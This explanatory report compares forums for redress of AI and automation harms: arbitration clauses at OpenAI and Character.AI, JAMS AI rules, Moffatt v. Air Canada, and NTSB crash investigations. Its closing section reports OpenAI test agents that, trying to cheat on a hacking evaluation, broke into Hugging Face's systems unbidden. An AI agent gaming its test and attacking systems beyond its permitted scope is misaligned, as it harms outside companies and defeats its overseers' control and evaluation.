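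OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, cover any claim about its services, even one that arose before the terms existed. A user with a complaint must first notify OpenAI and try to settle for 60 days. Either side may then file with National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), a private company. A single arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or a California lawyer, normally holds the hearing by video. Users give up their right to a jury and to a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. They can still go to small claims court, and can opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account.

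The terms also limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the limit is $240. It applies only as far as the law allows, and courts often refuse to enforce such limits when someone has suffered a physical injury.

If the clause bound Scott Winters, an arbitrator would decide whether OpenAI owed him money for his embolism. A court would probably consider his request for changes to the chatbot only afterwards, because the terms postpone claims for court orders that protect the public. The clause can't normally bind people who never used ChatGPT, such as the victims in Tumbler Ridge. Whether it binds bereaved relatives may depend on the state. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2009 that a worker's arbitration agreement also bound his family when they sued over his death, while California courts have usually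 let families sue in court, except in some medical cases.

Character.AI uses JAMS, one of the main American arbitration providers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause requiring users to bring claims individually, and Terms.Law (2026) adds that they have one year to do so. X, the social network that offers the chatbot Grok, sends disputes to courts in Tarrant County, Texas, but it also has a class action waiver, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. For small losses, the waiver probably matters more than the choice between judge and arbitrator, since few people will pursue $50 alone before either.

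Lawyers have made individual arbitration expensive for companies by filing thousands of claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash, a food delivery company, to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers one by one, which would cost the company at least $1,900 per courier. Under OpenAI's terms, when the same lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, NAM groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. For 1,000 claims, OpenAI would then pay 20 sets of fees instead of 1,000, though the 20 arbitrators might reach different decisions.

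A suit filed in May 2026 will test the clause. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI let outsiders collect what people typed into ChatGPT, and wants to sue on behalf of millions of users. According to *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a commentary by the law firm FKKS, the damages could be $5,000 per violation. If the waiver holds, very few of those users are likely to claim anything.

### Can the clause bind a child?

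In most American states, people under 18 can cancel their contracts, so arbitration clauses seem hard to enforce against children, though one Texas family needed ten months to get past one.

The boy's mother, who uses the name Jane Doe but is not the Jane Doe suing OpenAI, sued Character Technologies in December 2024. She testified in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) that her son had become paranoid and cut himself after months on Character.AI. The company argued that he had accepted its terms, including a $100 limit on its liability, when he was 15.

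Her lawyers described the next ten months in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). The family agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause applied, because a company that loses that argument in court can appeal immediately and, since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, the trial judge must halt the case until the appeal ends. In a court filing quoted in MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025), the parents called this a "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy. Their lawyers allege that the company then paid the arbitrator's fees late, and that it made the boy, who was in residential treatment, answer questions under oath, then questioned him for no more than ten minutes. This is one side's account, but the court's timetable shows the delay.

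The arbitrator ruled for the family, and Mealey's' *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that a federal magistrate judge let the case resume in October 2025. Accounts of the arbitrator's reason differ. The lawyers told the senators that the arbitrator had found the clause unenforceable against a minor, while Mealey's reports a finding that the claims fell outside the clause. The first reason would help almost any child, but the second would help only those with similar claims. Either way, the award binds nobody else, so the next family may have to argue the point again. Families in Texas were among those who settled with Character Technologies in January 2026.

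Courts have ruled both ways on whether claims about children and video games must go to arbitration. *Roblox Can't Get Teen Grooming Suit Arbitrated* (Field, 2025) reports that a California judge kept a boy's case against the gaming platform Roblox in court under a federal law that lets people who allege sexual assault or harassment refuse arbitration. In *Orellana v. Roblox Corporation*, a mother alleged that her children were addicted to video games, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida sent her claims against Epic Games to arbitration. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*, a federal court in California did the same with the claims of a girl whose lawyers had written to cancel all her contracts with the company. Her contract left disputes about its own validity to the arbitrator.

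That last detail may be decisive in many chatbot cases. OpenAI's terms appear to leave disputes about enforceability to the San Francisco courts, so families should avoid the extra step the Does had to take, though OpenAI could still appeal. The law on sexual harassment could also help, because many parents allege that chatbots had sexual conversations with their children, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot's messages count as harassment.

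### How JAMS would arbitrate an AI dispute

JAMS's *Artificial Intelligence Disputes Clause and Rules* (2024) apply when the parties choose them, or when a dispute concerns AI and the contract names no other rules. A case would run like this:

1. The claimant files a demand, and the company has 14 days to respond.
2. JAMS sends both sides a list of at least five arbitrators with experience of technical disputes. Each side may strike two names and ranks the others, and the candidate with the best combined ranking gets the case.
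3. The two sides exchange the documents they rely on. Each may question one opposing witness under oath before the hearing, unless the arbitrator allows more.
4. The hearing starts within about 135 days of the first conference. The arbitrator need not follow the courts' rules of evidence.
5. The arbitrator issues an award within 30 days of the end of the hearing, with a short statement of reasons.

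Under that timetable, a claimant would have a decision within about six months of the first conference. The Benavides family waited more than six years from the crash to the verdict. But arbitrators can extend every deadline, and the Does' experience suggests that a reluctant company can delay the start of the timetable by months.

A party that loses in arbitration has little recourse. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for corruption, evident bias, serious misconduct or a decision outside the arbitrator's powers, but not because the arbitrator misread the law or the chat logs. JAMS offers an appeal to other arbitrators only if both sides agree in writing, and a company that has just won has no reason to agree.

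The JAMS rules are strongest on access to the AI system. A company may have to let experts inspect its models, software and training data in a secure environment that the company sets up and from which the experts may remove nothing. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, and it could give an injured user more access to a model than most people ever get. If both sides ask, the arbitrator appoints neutral experts, from JAMS's own list where possible, and the parties normally split the cost. Either side can therefore block neutral experts, whereas Judge Pointer could appoint his panel on breast implants without anyone's permission.

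The limits on document disclosure are less suited to AI. A company need not search its backups, or hand over metadata beyond email headers, unless the claimant shows a "compelling need". An investigator would look in the metadata for the time of each message and the version of the model that answered it, and a retired model may exist only in a backup. A claimant can argue for an exception, but often without knowing what the company has kept. An arbitrator who finds that a company broke the rules can assume that missing evidence was unfavourable to the company.

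JAMS, the arbitrator, the parties and their lawyers must keep the award and all details of the case, including the experts' findings, confidential unless a court challenge or another law requires disclosure. JAMS keeps electronically filed documents for only 30 days after a case ends. A company that arbitrates often knows how its earlier cases were decided, but new claimants can't read those awards.

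### Who wins

Nobody seems to have published outcomes for AI claims, so the best evidence comes from employees whose employers required arbitration. California makes arbitration providers publish basic data on such cases. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) uses these data to examine all 3,945 such cases that the American Arbitration Association closed between 2003 and 2007. Employees won 21.4% of the 1,213 cases that arbitrators decided after a hearing, compared with about 36% of trials in federal court. The typical winning award was $36,500, also much lower than in court.

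| Employer | Employee win rate |
|---|---|
| Appeared in one case | 31.6% |
| Appeared in several cases | 16.9% |
| Several cases, but new to this arbitrator | 18.6% |
| Several cases, and had met this arbitrator before | 12.0% |

The last two rows look the most damaging, because arbitrators depend on being chosen for their income and a large employer can choose them again. Colvin and Gough (2015) found the same pattern in 2,802 awards over 11 years. They estimated that an employee had a 17.9% chance of winning when the employer first appeared before an arbitrator, and a 4.5% chance after the employer had appeared before that arbitrator 25 times.

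In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used about 9,000 disputes between American investors and their brokers to study how arbitration might come to favour companies. Nearly all securities disputes go to arbitration, so the results aren't skewed by strong cases going to court instead. A computer also draws up the list of candidate arbitrators at random. Some arbitrators consistently favoured the industry and others the investors. Those who favoured the industry were 40% more likely to be selected, even though both sides could strike names from the list.

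Letting each side strike names from a list of arbitrators can favour the side that knows them better. Suppose, for example, that two of the five people on a list favour companies, two favour consumers and one is neutral. The company has met them all and strikes the two who favour consumers. The consumer knows none of them and strikes two at random. Only one of the ten possible pairs contains both arbitrators who favour companies, so at least one of them remains nine times out of ten. A consumer's lawyer who also knew the arbitrators could offset the company's advantage, and Egan and colleagues found that better-informed investors did choose more favourable arbitrators.

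Their model also suggests that if arbitrators compete to be chosen and only one side knows their records, all of them have a reason to favour that side. The remedy they support is to give both parties less say in choosing the arbitrator. JAMS's AI rules may make the problem worse, since they restrict the list to people with technical experience, and a smaller pool means that the same companies and arbitrators will meet more often.

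### The case for arbitration

Defenders of arbitration argue that its win rates differ from those in court because the cases differ. Federal judges dismiss many weak employment claims before trial, so the claims that reach a jury are stronger than those that reach an arbitrator. Large employers also often have internal complaint procedures that settle good claims early. This is a fair objection to comparing arbitration with trials, and it may explain much of the gap between employers with one case and employers with several. It explains less of the gap between arbitrators an employer has faced before and those it has not, although the largest employers are the most likely to face the same arbitrator twice. Chew (2011) notes that earlier research found employees doing better in arbitration than in court, but more comprehensive studies found the opposite. No study has had outsiders review arbitration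 files, as Studdert and colleagues did for malpractice claims, so it is unclear which forum decides more cases correctly.

Arbitration has an advantage in time and cost. Colvin's cases took about a year to reach an award, roughly half as long as an employment trial. Arbitration fees averaged $6,340 per case overall and $11,070 in cases decided by an award after a hearing, and the employer usually paid all but a small filing fee. *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, puts overhead at 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on American injury suits. That is far above the share found in malpractice cases, but even at the lower share, a cheaper forum could save a lot of money.

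The same essay criticizes lawsuits for hiding useful information under confidentiality agreements. Arbitration hides more of it, because a lawsuit leaves a public complaint and rulings even when it ends in a confidential settlement. The American Arbitration Association's *Mediation*, which promotes talks led by a neutral person as the first resort in AI disputes, describes the risk of an "unfavorable precedent" as a drawback of going to court. Avoiding that precedent benefits a company, but other users and developers lose a ruling they could have relied on.

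Speed and low fees also help only people who file. In 2015 the *New York Times* counted 505 American consumers who had gone to arbitration over $2,500 or less in the previous five years. The formula for how much of a harm's cost reaches the developer includes the share of victims who claim, and when that share is so small, almost no improvement in the other terms can make up for it.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

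British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is a public forum for small claims. *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, by the Canadian law firm AHBL, describes it as Canada's first online tribunal, with jurisdiction over claims of up to C$5,000. The tribunal's best-known decision concerns a chatbot.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied within a week, and learned that the airline didn't give the discount after travel. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline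 had noted the problem to update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

Moffatt filed a claim for C$880 without a lawyer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that an employee represented the airline and that the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case from documents alone. Air Canada made four main arguments:

- It was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.
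- The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule.
- The terms of its tariff, the contract for the flight, protected it.
- It had already offered a C$200 coupon.

Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relied. He called Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site, because customers had no reason to trust one part of it over another. The airline's argument based on its tariff failed because it hadn't given Rivers the relevant part, and its coupon offer didn't settle the claim because Moffatt had never accepted it.

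The airline also produced no evidence of what the discounted fare would have been. Moffatt said an agent had quoted about C$380 each way. Rivers accepted this figure, assuming that Air Canada would have produced any contrary evidence it had. On 14 February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 within 14 days, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

Moffatt should have received C$20 more in damages, because Rivers made two arithmetic errors in the airline's favour. He put the two original tickets at C$1,630.36, but the prices he lists add up to C$1,640.36. He also put the discounted outbound ticket at C$474.23, but its parts add up to C$464.23. Anyone can find these errors because the tribunal published its calculations. When an award is confidential, only the two sides can see such errors, and one side benefits from them.

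### What each forum finds, and who hears of it

| | Arbitration under JAMS's AI rules | Civil Resolution Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of decision-maker | The parties, from a list | The tribunal |
| Access to the AI system | Experts may inspect it | None in *Moffatt* |
| Cost of a decision | Probably thousands of dollars | C$125 in fees in *Moffatt*, which the airline repaid |
| Challenge in court | On very narrow grounds | Judicial review |
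| Reasons | Confidential | Published |

Rivers reached a reliable finding of fault because the case was easy. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's false statement, and the airline's own website contradicted it. Rivers didn't learn why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada gave him no information about what kind of system it was, so we can't tell from the decision whether a language model made up the rule or someone had typed an outdated one into a script. He also found the airline careless without hearing what it had done to test the chatbot. That is reasonable when a company offers no defence of its testing, but a careful company that submitted equally little evidence would also lose.

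This procedure would struggle with Winters's claim, where the parties dispute what caused the injury and much of the evidence is on OpenAI's servers. An arbitrator with expert inspectors is better equipped to find the cause, but could not tell other developers what it was. The tribunal publicly set out a legal rule that a company is responsible for its chatbot's statements as it is for the rest of its website. The rule has limited force. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* likens the tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court, and its decisions bind no other court. They can also be challenged in a higher court, as another of its airline decisions was in the B.C. Supreme Court's *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025). But companies and lawyers in other countries can read the reasoning and cite it.

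An award of C$812 would not change an airline's budget for testing. The average fees for an employment case that reached an award were more than ten times as high, and a company facing fees that high would do better to refund the ticket. Air Canada promised to fix the chatbot after Moffatt complained, a year before the decision, so the decision did not prompt that promise. The publicity probably affected other companies more than the award did.

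American users of ChatGPT or Character.AI have a similar option, because their arbitration clauses make an exception for small claims. In California, an individual can claim up to $12,500 in small claims court. The judge hears both sides in person but rarely writes reasons that others could use.

Arbitration could be more open without losing its speed. American securities arbitrators already publish their awards online, usually without reasons, and Egan and colleagues used these records in their study. An arbitration provider could publish its awards in AI claims with the user's name removed, and add the model's version, the type of failure and a paragraph of reasons. The secure inspection rules would still protect the company's code. But companies choose the provider and might avoid one that published its awards, so a legislature would probably have to require publication.

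## The US transport accident board and automated cars

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't award compensation, as an arbitrator can. But it publishes its reasons and most of its evidence, while an arbitrator can keep the reasons for an award secret. The NTSB has investigated several deaths involving cars that steered themselves, so its record is a good guide to what an investigation board could do about AI.

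Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. It made the NTSB a separate agency in 1974, because the department runs and regulates much of what an investigator may need to criticise. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, but it chooses which road accidents to investigate.

### From the crash to the vote

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* and the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describe most of the procedure. A major road investigation goes like this:

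1. The highway office picks a crash because it killed many people, involved a new technology or exposed a national problem. It sends an investigator in charge and five specialists, who cover the vehicle, the road, the driver's behaviour, the injuries and the company that operated the vehicle.
2. The team documents the scene, secures the wreckage and copies electronic records. In 2025 the NTSB's engineers extracted data from 529 recorders and other devices across all kinds of transport.
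3. If a company or witness won't hand something over, the NTSB's lawyers can issue a subpoena.
4. The NTSB invites organisations involved in the crash, usually including the manufacturer, to join the investigation as "parties" and lend their technical experts.
5. Investigators publish a preliminary report, usually within 30 days, and later put their factual reports in a public file called the docket.
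6. Staff draft findings, a "probable cause" and safety recommendations. The board's members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, discuss the draft in public and vote on it.

The board votes on few cases. In 2025 it adopted 18 reports, while its office directors issued another 1,418, nearly all on aviation accidents.

An NTSB finding of probable cause usually includes several contributing factors. Under the agency's regulations, its investigations don't determine liability, but its findings can still be very critical. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately. Most readers would call that blame, but the NTSB didn't decide whether Boeing had broken a legal duty, and the finding itself imposed no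 penalty.

The Boeing case also shows that a subpoena can't recover evidence that was never recorded or has been erased. Factory workers had opened the panel without making the required record, so Boeing had none to hand over, and the cockpit recorder had taped over its audio. When a streetcar driver near Boston ran a double-red signal in October 2024, the NTSB couldn't find out why because the cab had no camera. The transit authority began fitting cameras to all its streetcars the following April. An investigator of AI harms with the same legal powers would have the same problem if a developer had kept no logs.

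The NTSB uses its party system to make up for its lack of inside knowledge. Parties help collect and check the facts and may submit their own proposed conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis. Parties sign an agreement not to release information about the investigation without permission. They can't send lawyers or insurers, and injured people and their representatives can't join.

### Why a jury can't read the report

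Federal law bars the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Congress wrote an early version of the rule for air crashes in 1938. Under the regulations, lawyers may use the staff's factual reports, but not the board's own report, which contains its analysis and finding of probable cause. Investigators may testify about facts they observed but may not give opinions.

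The rule is sensible because, without it, jurors might simply adopt a federal agency's conclusion even though nobody had cross-examined the people who reached it. Companies would also treat each investigation as the first round of a lawsuit and fight over every sentence, and investigators would spend much of their time as witnesses.

The rule only partly protects a company that cooperates, because the other side can still obtain the underlying logs and documents through discovery. It also means that injured people must pay their own experts to prove again what public investigators have already worked out. But the rule restrains both sides, as a crash in California shows.

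### One crash, two forums

On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving a Tesla Model X along a highway in Mountain View with Autopilot on. Near a left-hand exit, the car steered out of its lane into the paved triangle that separates the exit from the main road. With no slower car in front, it accelerated from 62 to 71 miles per hour and hit the end of a concrete barrier. Huang died of his injuries. Another car had crushed the barrier's protective cushion 11 days earlier, and the state had not replaced it.

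Tesla joined the investigation as a party. Within days it published data from the car and said that Huang had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view before the impact, and that the car hadn't detected his hands on the wheel for six seconds. In April the NTSB removed Tesla as a party for releasing information that investigators hadn't yet checked. Tesla said it had chosen to leave. The NTSB could still demand the company's records, but it lost the routine help of the engineers who understood them best.

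The board voted on 25 February 2020 and found that Autopilot had steered into the triangle because of the system's limitations. It found that Huang hadn't reacted because he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's check on driver attention, which measured force on the steering wheel, was ineffective and had contributed to the crash, the board added. It criticised the California Highway Patrol for not reporting the crushed cushion and the state's transport department for slow repairs.

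The board did not have to assign each cause a percentage of responsibility, so it could address each one separately. In one of nine new recommendations, it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to examine whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk and to use its enforcement powers if so. The board also asked phone makers to block distracting functions while a car is moving, and asked Apple, as Huang's employer, to ban its staff from using phones at the wheel.

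The board also repeated two recommendations it had made in 2017 after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. It had asked six carmakers to make their systems work only on the roads they were designed for and to find a better way of checking drivers' attention. All but Tesla replied. The board had made that request 19 months before the Key Largo crash that led to *Benavides v. Tesla*.

Huang's family sued Tesla and the state of California in 2019. Their lawyers obtained testimony about the staged promotional video and a 2016 email in which Tesla's then president told Elon Musk, the chief executive, that he had been so absorbed in messages and calls while using Autopilot that he had missed his exits. The email was strong evidence that Tesla's leadership knew how people used the system. Tesla argued that Huang had been playing a game. The case settled in April 2024.

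| | NTSB investigation | Family's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | February 2020, 23 months after the crash | April 2024, six years after the crash |
| Conclusion about the cause | Autopilot's limitations, a distracted driver, weak monitoring and a damaged barrier | None |
| Money for the family | None | Undisclosed |
| Made public | Full report, factual files and nine new recommendations | Some testimony and emails, through court filings |
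| Changes requested of Tesla | Limits on where Autopilot works and better attention checks | None made public |

If the case had gone to trial, the evidence rule would have stopped the family from telling jurors that the NTSB had faulted Tesla's driver monitoring. It would also have stopped Tesla from telling them that the NTSB thought Huang was probably distracted by a game. Both sides could still have used the data from his car and phone.

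The NTSB was much faster than the lawsuit and explained far more about the crash. But its investigators were looking for ways to prevent future crashes, and they did not find the email or the truth about the video. The family's lawyers found both because they had to show what Tesla knew. The public would have learned less about the company's conduct from the board's report alone.

### What Tesla and the regulator did next

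Tesla began using a camera inside its cars to check drivers' attention in May 2021. That August NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars. The recall was a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned Autopilot on, and suspended it for people who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Because crashes had continued, NHTSA opened another investigation in April 2024 to examine whether the recall had worked. It noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the fix and could reverse it.

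The board's 2020 recommendation probably helped, since NHTSA's investigation was much like the one the board had requested 18 months earlier. But NHTSA said it opened the investigation because of a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, so the recommendation was not the only cause. The lawsuit ended after the recall, but the prospect of a trial may have added some pressure.

The delay is the more important result. The board had identified the main precautions by September 2017, and a regulator with the power to require them obtained a partial version more than six years later. Meanwhile, the board could do little but repeat its recommendations. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Musk in October 2021 that the 2017 recommendations were still unanswered.

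### The Tempe crash

Five days before Huang's crash, an Uber test car driven by the company's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid sudden stops for false alarms.

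Investigators then examined Uber's decisions. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It had no safety manager and no formal safety plan, and its supervisors rarely watched the footage from inside the cars, which could have shown that Vasquez was using her phone.

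In November 2019 the board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision as contributing factors and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The courts never examined most of this. Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber within two weeks. In March 2019, eight months before the board published its conclusions, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation.

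Prosecutors and investigators agreed that Vasquez should have been watching the road, so their conclusions don't conflict. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a particular crime, and most of Uber's decisions weren't crimes. Other developers could do very little with her conviction, but they could use the NTSB's account of the one-second delay and the discarded tracking data to check their own software. A researcher identified 24 sources of risk from the public files on this crash.

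### How often people follow the recommendations

The NTSB can't require anyone to follow its safety recommendations, but it reports that recipients carried out the recommended action in 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed, out of more than 15,700 issued since 1967. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%.

These figures also somewhat overstate the NTSB's success, because a recommendation that somebody has resisted for years doesn't count as a failure until the NTSB closes it. The NTSB had 1,143 open recommendations in September 2025. If all of those count as not yet adopted, the overall rate falls to about 75%. The NTSB also decides for itself what counts as adoption, and it accepts alternatives that it considers good enough. Adoption also doesn't prove that a change saved lives.

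Highway safety accounted for 454 of the NTSB's 1,143 open recommendations, or 40%. At the end of 2025, the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations to which the NTSB considered their responses unacceptable. NHTSA had 62 of these, the most of any agency, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 60. NHTSA is the agency that would have to turn the board's proposals about automated cars into rules.

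Refusing an NTSB recommendation has few consequences. The Transportation Department must reply within 90 days, but it doesn't have to agree. In one case from 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to define "aerial work" in its regulations, to stop operators from exploiting an exception. The FAA replied that its guidance to inspectors was enough and declined to do more, so the NTSB closed the recommendation and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable. A private company doesn't have to reply at all.

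The NTSB's work also leads to safety improvements without formal recommendations. It counted 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025. After a light rail train hit a barrier at the end of its track in Norristown, Pennsylvania, for example, the operator worked with investigators to cut the approach speed at its terminal stations from 15 miles per hour to 5. A company taking part in an investigation can fix a fault before the report is written. Only five of the 356 actions concerned highways, though, which suggests that this works better where the NTSB deals with the same few operators repeatedly.

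### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Within six weeks the NTSB found that the gap between a helicopter route and aircraft using one of the runways was too small, and issued its first recommendations. The Transportation Secretary acted at once. The FAA already had records of thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport but had not closed the route.

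The full investigation took a year and, according to the NTSB (2026), produced 74 findings, 50 recommendations and more than 19,000 pages of published evidence. One recommendation concerns ADS-B technology. Most aircraft in busy airspace must have ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but they don't need ADS-B In, which receives the broadcasts of others. In a simulation, a system using ADS-B In would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds and again 35 seconds before the collision. The NTSB had been recommending the technology for years before the accident.

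Making every aircraft carry new equipment is expensive, and the dispute moved to Congress. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill that included the requirement, but a House bill, the ALERT Act, left it out. On 26 February 2026 the NTSB said it couldn't support the House bill and published a side-by-side comparison with its own recommendations. House leaders then accepted the board's technical help. The NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), issued on 25 March, confirmed that the revised text would address the board's recommendations once the agencies had carried it out.

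The House passed its bill in April. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that the two chambers then began their August recess without agreeing on a single version. Homendy called the delay a "continued and unacceptable risk to public safety". On 15 September the victims' relatives were still urging Congress and regulators to act, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB News Updates*.

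The NTSB had influence, since a major bill changed within a month of its public objection. But more than 19 months after the collision there was still no law, even though 67 people had died and the NTSB had a finished investigation, a clear technical fix and almost no opposition in the Senate. An AI board would often be in a weaker position, because its recommendations would be about software that few legislators understand, and there might be no regulator like the FAA to receive them.

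### Objections to the model

The NTSB is small for its job. It had 416 employees in September 2025, down from 445 the year before, and its highway office has about 37 positions. That office launched 16 investigations in 2025, while the country has more than 35,000 fatal road crashes a year. In early 2024, Ford cars on partial automation hit stationary vehicles in two fatal crashes. The office finished its work on them on 31 March 2026, more than two years later. NHTSA, by contrast, reviewed 956 reported crashes in its Autopilot investigation.

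The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can explain how a crash happened but usually not how common that kind of crash is. This matters less for automated systems than for human drivers, because every car with the same software shares the same flaw, and one well-chosen case can reveal it. But the NTSB tends to take prominent cases, so a fault that causes many minor injuries could escape its attention indefinitely.

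The NTSB's dependence on manufacturers worries critics more. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study the board commissioned from the research organisation RAND, warned that parties facing lawsuits had a conflict of interest and urged the board to draw more on independent experts. The Tempe simulations illustrate the problem. Volvo had a commercial interest in showing that its brakes would have worked, but it also knew the system best. In Mountain View, investigators needed Tesla's help to interpret data in a format that only Tesla fully understood.

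The published results don't suggest that parties control the conclusions. Boeing and Uber were both parties, and the reports criticized both. A party could more easily influence which facts investigators notice, and readers of the final report couldn't detect that. Removing a party is a weak sanction because it hurts the investigation at least as much as the company. Investigators would depend on the parties even more in AI cases, because few people outside the leading developers have trained models as large as theirs.

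The last objection is about independence from government. The board's members have fixed terms, but in May 2025 the White House removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. An AI board would investigate some of the country's most valuable companies, which have close ties to politicians, so its members would need at least as much protection as the transport board's.

### The Katy crash

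Nobody has measured the NTSB's accuracy by having outsiders reinvestigate a sample of its cases, but a Tesla crash near Houston in April 2021 shows that the agency can correct a mistaken first account. After the crash killed two men, local police believed that nobody had been in the driver's seat, according to Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021). The NTSB examined the damaged steering wheel and the car's data recorder, and found that both front seats had been occupied. It later attributed the crash to speeding by a driver impaired by alcohol and sedatives.

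The second investigation is still open. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a brick house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, aged 76, who was inside. The driver told authorities he had been using Tesla's driver-assistance software. The car had Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system than Autopilot that still requires the driver to stay in control.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), its preliminary report of 15 July, confirms that the driver had turned the system on. But the car's data indicate that he overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone and went straight on where the road ended at a junction.

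Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that the software wasn't to blame. That may be right, but the board hasn't yet determined a probable cause. The data don't show why the driver floored the pedal or whether he understood what the car would do. They also don't settle whether the car should have accepted full acceleration towards a house. According to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026), the NTSB plans to examine the driver's engagement and performance as well as the system's.

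Tesla is again a party to the investigation. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, who had testified about the staged video, posted the pedal data on X three days after the crash. Tesla lost its place in the Mountain View investigation over a similar disclosure in 2018. This time the NTSB opened its case two days after the post, so Tesla wasn't yet bound by a party agreement. The preliminary report is consistent with what he wrote.

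Avila's family has sued Tesla and the driver over the crash, according to ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026). ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports the driver's arrest, and NHTSA has opened its own investigation. The NTSB expects to publish its final report between June 2027 and June 2028. The family's lawyers will be able to use the pedal data in court, but not the board's conclusion about what caused the crash.

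## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach: an investigation by invitation

No American board has powers like the NTSB's to investigate hacking by AI, so when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI chose the outside investigators and set the limits of their work.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI models when agents running on them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

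### From the first disclosure to the reports

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous AI agent had accessed some internal datasets and credentials. The company had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose model was responsible.

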